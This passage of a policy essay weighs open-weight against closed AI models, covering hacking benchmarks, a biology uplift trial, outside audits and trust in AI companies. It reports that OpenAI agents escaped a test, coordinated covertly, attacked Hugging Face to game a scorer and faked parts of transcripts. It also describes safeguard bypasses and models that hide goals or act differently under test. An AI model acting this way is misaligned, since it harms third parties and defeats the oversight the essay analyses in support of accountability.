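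The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks. One is a company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the best closed models at hacking.

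AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. But AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The open models were also cheaper. AISI calculated that one long run on a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Low prices help both attackers and defenders, since criminals can make more attempts and volunteers can check more code.

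AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result, judging GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6. Other tests have produced very different results. The two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI reported a score of 32% for K3, while The Decoder reported an average of 76.2% for the leading US models.

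However, the open-weight GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 in a smaller test by security researchers at dualuse. The test had ten scenarios based on flaws the researchers had found themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. A lag measured on one set of tasks therefore does not reliably predict how soon an open model will be able to carry out a particular attack.

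AISI also warned that its result did not show how quickly open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April. Z.ai partly answered that question within weeks.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners would get the model first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

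Z.ai defended the release by arguing that small teams need tools for cyber-defence too. It had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But Z.ai, like other developers of open-weight models, cannot make people who download the model use the screening or monitoring.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, though press accounts of the licence differ. Whichever licence applies, criminals are unlikely to obey it.

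A month later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. These figures count only complete attacks, so they are not comparable with K3's score of 32%, which includes partial progress.

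Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes further tests in which GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in four of 100 tasks drawn at random from a harder internal set. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed all 100. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser, wireless and graphics drivers, and network device software.

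Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, and that the same abilities could also help defenders.

Anthropic was about to list its shares and competes with Z.ai for customers. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) points out this commercial interest and notes that Z.ai's model needs powerful hardware. That requirement would stop some amateurs, but criminals can rent computers, and Z.ai also makes a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The test also doesn't show that Claude's safeguards would hold against skilled attackers, who have often bypassed the safeguards of closed models.

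Other testers support Anthropic's claim about the model's ability, with reservations. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models began making similar progress about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

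Irregular also found that some scores may be unreliable because the model had memorised code in training. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, and memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs examined. Sometimes the model got its first clue this way, though at other times the memory only confirmed what it had already worked out. A model that recognises altered code may do much worse on code it has never seen.

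Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability to find new flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when the researchers behind CyberGym looked for new ones, 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed flaws. Attackers and defenders both have to sort the real flaws from the rest.

Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did. This fault probably matters more to defenders than to attackers. A hospital that lets an AI agent work on its own network needs the agent to follow its instructions, while a criminal attacking that network cares much less about what else breaks.

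Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training. OpenAI had found that further training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, but Z.ai had far more time and money than the attacker OpenAI imagined. Z.ai's success shows that a test at release cannot establish a permanent limit on what a published model might do, because someone with enough resources can keep training it for years.

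### What a few months are worth

GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so keeping Mythos Preview closed did not keep its abilities from attackers for long. But it gave selected defenders a head start, long enough for software companies to do a lot of work.

Suppose that defenders find a flaw and publish a fix on the day a closed model arrives. If half of the machines that are still vulnerable install the fix in every period of h months, the share still exposed after L months is

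2^(−L/h)

The table shows that share for three kinds of system and three lengths of head start. The update speeds are invented, but the head starts are Z.ai's two-week delay and the two ends of AISI's estimate.

| Time for half the remaining machines to update | Exposed after 2 weeks | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks, as with a browser that updates itself | 50% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
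| 1 month, as with well-run office computers | 71% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 1 year, as with some hospital or factory equipment | 97% | 79% | 67% |

A four-month head start removes most of the exposure for browsers and office computers, but even seven months leaves two-thirds of rarely updated machines open to attack. Two weeks is short for all three, although Z.ai's partners could use the time to find flaws and start writing fixes.

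The calculation is optimistic because defenders need time to find a flaw and write the fix before anyone can install it. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which leaves anyone who has not yet updated in more danger than before. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined the two into a working attack. This took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40.

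Zhang points out that attackers also need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every machine. If a company has 10,000 office computers and 6% remain exposed, an attacker can choose from 600. The defenders' head start makes a successful attack less likely and limits its scale, but may not prevent it.

In biology, there is no fix to install, and Amodei expects defence against an engineered virus to take years. If it took three years, a seven-month head start would cover less than a fifth of that time. Vaccine makers also could not use those months well, because they would not know which virus to prepare for.

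While a model stays closed, governments could introduce general protections, such as requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. That might take months rather than years if the law were ready. But keeping a model closed for seven months achieves little if governments don't use the time.

### What the biology trial found

It is harder to measure how much models help with biological weapons than with hacking. A researcher can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. Making a virus takes manual work, equipment and weeks of practice, and a model's answers to written questions may not show whether the model could help someone do it.

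On written tests, models outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Hong and co-authors tested whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

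Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the main series of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but that could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

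These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025. If those models had turned novices into competent virologists, far more than four of the 77 would have finished. The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people finished in either group. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the completion rate by AI about three times in four.

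A moderate effect on each task could matter because the effects can multiply. If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three tasks, and success at one did not affect the others, they would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The completion figures show no sign of this, but nine people are too few to rule it out.

The trial provides little direct evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, which are more capable than those the novices used. Users have also had more practice getting help from AI. The trial did not include trained biologists, who might use a model differently. A small benefit to a skilled person could be more dangerous than a large benefit to a novice who still cannot finish the work.

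High scores on written tests do not prove that a model helps people in a laboratory. This limitation applies to the gpt-oss study too, because OpenAI tested the model's answers but did not have novices use the model in a laboratory.

### Making open models safer before release

One method is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and co-authors tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text about subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

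The filtered models had much less knowledge of those subjects but did as well as before on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who do not know what to look for. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

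OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered some hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut this way. Once neither model refused requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

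The two results are compatible because O'Brien and co-authors tried to remove particular subjects altogether, whereas OpenAI mainly reduced the amount of biology. A model trained on half as much biology text could still learn most of the subject, because the texts repeat one another. OpenAI also compared two different models instead of training the same model with and without the removed text, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

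Modular training, which Anthropic has researched with AE Studio, is another possible method. It aims to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of a model, which the developer can leave out of the version it publishes. If this works, a developer could train one model, give the complete version to vetted researchers and publish the rest. To be convincing, the method would have to pass the same test as filtering, in which well-resourced people try hard to teach the published version the missing knowledge.

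Both methods suit biology better than hacking. A model can be excellent at programming with no knowledge of how to enhance a virus. It is hard to imagine a model that can find and repair flaws in a program but cannot recognise a flaw that an attacker could use. In its announcement of GLM-5.3, Z.ai said the model's hacking skills emerged along with better coding. Filtering may eventually make it safer to publish models with extensive knowledge of biology, but it is unlikely to do the same for models that write very good software.

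### What defenders have found, and how criminals use closed models

The best evidence that AI models help defenders comes from closed models. Anthropic says partners with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and OpenAI has reported hundreds in Linux using GPT-6 Cyber. Neither total measures how many flaws the software's owners have fixed or how many users have installed the fixes. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed, and a leaked list of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

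There is less evidence of this kind for open models, partly because nobody keeps a count. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems in July, after closed models had refused. The flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with GLM-5.3 are also evidence that open models can help defenders, since someone protecting those drivers and devices could have found them the same way. Open models are particularly useful to people Anthropic and OpenAI have not chosen as partners.

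Attackers have used closed models too. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Three months later it reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. They got past its safeguards by posing as security testers. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

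These cases show that an attacker does not need open weights. They also show that a provider can notice hackers, close their accounts and warn the victims, as Anthropic did.

Comparing open and closed models by the number of known attacks would be misleading. Anthropic can report the misuse of Claude because it can see what its customers do. Nobody can watch all the copies of GLM-5.3, so a short list of known attacks would not show that criminals rarely use it.

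### What would settle the question in each field

In cybersecurity, the answer probably depends on how fast the software updates. Where updates arrive automatically, an open release several months after a comparable closed model may well help defenders more than attackers. Most of the serious flaws the closed model could find would be fixed by then, and small organisations would get a tool they could not get before. Hospitals and factories with equipment that nobody updates would be worse off, because the flaws would remain and many more people could exploit them.

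The most useful measurement would be the percentage of serious flaws found with restricted models that users have patched by the time an open model can exploit them. Anthropic and its partners could publish this figure for each type of system without naming the flaws. If it were 95% for browsers and 20% for hospital equipment, for example, governments would know where a longer delay would help most. Investigators could also record which model attackers used, when they can tell, to help correct the bias in the providers' own reports.

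In biology, nobody has shown that an open-weight model lets a novice make a weapon, and the one randomised trial found little benefit from older models. But if a model could let a novice do this, publishing its weights would probably help attackers more than defenders, because defence is so slow. The main uncertainty is how much current models add.

A larger version of the trial by Hong and co-authors could measure that. One group would use only the internet, a second would also have the best open-weight model with its refusals removed, and a third could use a filtered version of the model. The tasks could again be harmless. The trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate without AI.

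The researchers would also have to say which attackers the participants represent. Zhang proposes specifying six characteristics before such a test: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trial of novices working alone for two months could show whether a model is safe to give to people like them, but researchers would need a separate trial for a small team of trained biologists working for a year.

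## Can outsiders check closed models well enough?

Anthropic and Irregular could test GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai's permission, because anyone could download it. Outsiders can test a closed model only in the ways its developer allows, and an unreleased one only if the developer gives them access. Supporters of open and closed models both say that safety depends partly on independent scrutiny. If so, a developer can justify closing a model on safety grounds only if outsiders can still examine it well enough.

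### What each kind of access lets a researcher test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, a researcher can only send requests and read the answers. With white-box access, the researcher can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, records and the company's own test results. The table divides these further.

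| Access | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Study the model's answers, for example to see whether it gives safe medical advice |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further to see how easily its refusals disappear or hidden abilities emerge |
| Internal activations | Read and alter the numbers the model computes as it works, for example to find out whether it recognises a test |
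| Training data and records | Trace a behaviour to the texts or rewards that caused it |
| Full weights | Do everything in the first three rows on a private copy, without the provider's filters, limits or updates |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the system itself. But queries can easily miss rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, a tester who sends 3,000 independent requests has about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of seeing none. At that rate, a service that answered a billion requests a day would give a million dangerous answers daily. Sending more queries doesn't help if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

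Researchers led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic compared levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover that goal. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One team is too few to prove much, but the result is more believable because Anthropic sells the kind of access the fourth team had.

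### What researchers have learned from open weights

Miller and her co-authors counted more than 250 publications that needed open weights, across many kinds of research including safety. Two findings from 2025 show why safety researchers need open weights.

Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humans. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they didn't need the weights. To find out what had changed inside such a model, Soligo, Turner and co-authors needed to read its activations, so they used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. They found a similar pattern of activity in several badly behaved versions, and suppressing it greatly reduced the bad behaviour.

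Hua and co-authors trained an open-weight model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. They then altered its activations so that it acted during a test as it would with ordinary users. Someone who could only send queries would have seen just the test behaviour.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and reported that the model sometimes behaved worse when it was less aware that it was being tested. Closed developers can therefore use methods that outsiders develop on open models. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude, so they have to trust Anthropic's account of the result.

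### What closed developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives each company one point for every item it discloses from a list of 100, such as where its training data came from. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that every company became more secretive.

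IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a low score but have little reason to seek a high one. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so a low score partly reflects how little effort a company made.

xAI came joint last even though it had published the weights of older Grok models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the last two are known for open-weight models. Anthropic had the highest grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and does not sell models.

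The leading laboratories have become more secretive about how they build models. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. These examples don't show that laboratories publish fewer papers overall, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still publish a lot of safety research.

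### Inviting specialists in

Developers of closed models reply that invited specialists can check what the public cannot. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, under voluntary agreements. In 2025 the American institute chose the company Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. A few months later, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI.

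OpenAI and Anthropic also give some academics free use of their APIs, which makes queries cheaper but does not give researchers deeper access to the models.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, has had more access inside the companies than most outside evaluators. It accepts donations and free use of the companies' models, but no payment for its evaluations. In 2026 it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents internally, spending three weeks on each, and found new vulnerabilities in both. Open weights would not have revealed these vulnerabilities, because the monitoring systems are separate from the models.

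METR also disagrees with companies publicly. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model. METR kept its access and reviewed Anthropic's next report too.

A developer that knows a test's questions can train a model to pass it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Even a secret test may not predict a model's behavior in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often show little about a model's behavior outside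 the specific settings tested. This problem also affects open models.

### What outsiders could learn about the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what outsiders can and cannot find out without a developer's help. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Hugging Face could see from its own records what the agents had done. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI. But only OpenAI had records of what it had asked the agents to do and of the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

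OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spend six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

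The researchers could also explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had unknowingly given some agents impossible tasks. These agents worked out how to produce the codes that would count as success, but expected an automatic scorer to reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not built such a check, but the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get past it, rather than to steal the benchmark's answers.

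Published weights would have let outsiders rerun the models, but that would not have replaced this investigation, because the explanation depended on OpenAI's records of the original runs.

OpenAI largely controlled which records the researchers saw. At first it gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing, referred to a stage of a project. On their third visit, they received nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, which overlapped with the first set. They then learned that PHASEONE was an agent that coordinated much of the work. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

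OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The researchers also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers said that, apart from what they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

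OpenAI did not choose all of the difficulties. The researchers had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model had taken part in the incident, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Air-crash investigators have less reason to worry about this, because an airline cannot refuse to let them in.

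METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving at major developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI alone. The two counts may define incidents differently, but outsiders would need OpenAI's records to find out.

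### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to match it. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because attackers or competitors could use some of it. Evaluators could see that information and publish their conclusions.

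A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with those of two evaluators at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
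| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers only that training run at first |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
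| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to the September promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly question redactions.

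OpenAI's terms are much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

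Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators can examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms support that objection. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it was unable to check.

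Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

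Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. It pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing such commercial ties.

Good access for outside reviewers also does not let the public see the evidence. In a separate project that began before the September promise, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

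ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that withholding details made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too. Not helping others speed up is a plausible safety reason for secrecy, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas anyone with the hardware can repeat Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3.

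### Contracts, laws and uninvited testers

Outside checks of closed models can work, as METR has shown, but so far they have mostly been done on the developer's terms. The White House accord of September 2026, in which leading companies promised to use outside auditors, is voluntary. A contract could give evaluators firmer rights. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access. AVERI, an institute led by OpenAI's former policy research head Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance, so that a short review could not be mistaken for a deep audit.

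A contract binds only the companies that sign it. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted neutral investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes, granted by law if companies would not agree to them. The law could cover only incidents above a certain severity, so that companies would not face an investigation over every odd answer from a model.

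The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and its source code, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and fine a company that refuses access. The Commission could therefore examine a model even if the company had invited no evaluators, but the Act does not guarantee that the public would see the evidence.

Uninvited testers need a different kind of protection. Suppose a university researcher finds a phrase that makes a chatbot reveal strangers' home addresses. If she tests it thoroughly, she may break the company's terms of use, lose her account or be sued. The same phrase may also work on other companies' models, and she may not know whom to tell.

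Longpre and co-authors address these problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which borrows from software security. They propose three changes:

- Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws and follow agreed rules while testing.
- Companies would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, with a legal "safe harbour" for people who test in good faith.
- A shared system would pass each report to every developer whose products might have the same flaw.

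Companies could adopt the first two without revealing their weights or training data. They would still have to decide what counts as good faith, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher, as the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 did. Rules on how many people's data a tester may expose and how quickly she must report a flaw would help companies tell researchers from attackers. A safe harbour would let the researcher report the leaked addresses without fear of a lawsuit, but she would still need the company's records to find out how the addresses got into the model.

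## Is a stated mission a reason to trust an AI company?

Outsiders can check only part of what a closed developer does, usually on the developer's terms, and must rely on its statements for the rest. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic and Meta have also made large public promises. How much weight such statements deserve depends on what trust is and on what happens to a company that breaks its promises.

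### Good will, self-interest and evidence

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. On her account, people who trust someone rely on that person's good will towards them, which gives the person a chance to hurt them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours only relied on his habits, which were so regular that they could tell the time by them. If he had overslept one day, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them, because he did not keep his habits for their sake.

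A mission statement invites trust by presenting a company as well-meaning, but good intentions belong to people, who may leave. Of the four founders central to OpenAI's early history, Musk left the board in 2018 and Sutskever left the company in 2024. Someone who trusted OpenAI in 2015 because of those two men would have needed another reason to trust it by 2025.

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, gave a less demanding account in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). He thought we trust people when we believe it is in their interest to look after ours, usually because they want the relationship to continue. ChatGPT subscribers can cancel, so OpenAI has a reason to treat them well. But its mission covers all of humanity, including people who have nothing the company wants, such as a translator who loses her clients to a chatbot and has no subscription to cancel.

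The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that more trust is a poor goal, since we get cheated when we trust the wrong people. She would rather we ask who is trustworthy, and in what. In a later talk she said she might trust a teacher to teach a class but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, someone can trust OpenAI to keep ChatGPT running without trusting it to judge how dangerous its next model is.

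### Three tests for a mission

A mission statement is weak evidence of trustworthiness because any company can easily write one. Suppose half of all AI companies are trustworthy, and that 95% of those and 90% of the others publish a mission about benefiting humanity. Learning that a company has published such a mission raises the probability that it is trustworthy from 50% to only 51%. Suppose also that 60% of the trustworthy companies, but only 10% of the others, give an outside body the power to stop a release. Learning only that a company has done this raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

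A mission is better evidence if it passes three tests:

1. **Does it rule anything out?** There should be something profitable that the company would do without the mission and cannot do with it.
2. **Can outsiders see a breach?** If only the company knows whether it has kept its word, its word is all anyone has.
3. **Can anyone enforce it?** Somebody other than the company's managers should be able to stop a breach or make the company pay for it.

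Hardin's account shows how these fit together. Suppose that breaking a promise would earn a company G. If people find out, which has a probability of d, the company loses future business worth V and pays a penalty of P. Self-interest will keep the company honest only if

d × (V + P) > G

If a company would gain $1 billion by breaking its promise, lose $5 billion in business if exposed, and face no penalty, the chance of discovery must be above 20% for the company to expect to lose money by breaking it. A $5 billion penalty lowers that threshold to 10%. If the promise rules nothing out, nobody can catch the company breaking it, so the chance of discovery is zero and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

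### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI has stated its purpose in several ways since 2015. The judge in Musk's lawsuit quoted OpenAI's founding documents in a pre-trial order, which FindLaw reproduces as *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*. OpenAI has also stated its mission in the public tax returns that American charities file each year.

| Document | Stated aim | What it ruled out |
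|---|---|---|
| Founding documents, 2015 | AI technology that benefits the public, which OpenAI would "seek to open source" | Running OpenAI for anyone's private gain |
| Launch announcement, 2015 | Advancing AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | Letting a need for financial return steer the work |
| Charter, 2018 | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | Racing a careful, like-minded project that was close to building AGI |
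| Tax filing for 2023 | Building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Letting a need for financial return steer the work |
| Tax filing for 2024 | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | Nothing specific |
| *Our principles*, 2026 | The same | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's promise of openness was weak from the start, and much weaker than the ban on private gain. OpenAI promised only to "seek" to open-source its technology, and its certificate of incorporation added "when applicable", so a closed model would not clearly have broken the promise.

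In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. Keeping this promise would have required a great sacrifice, which makes it the most informative one in the table. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. Altman is vaguer in the 2026 principles, where he expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

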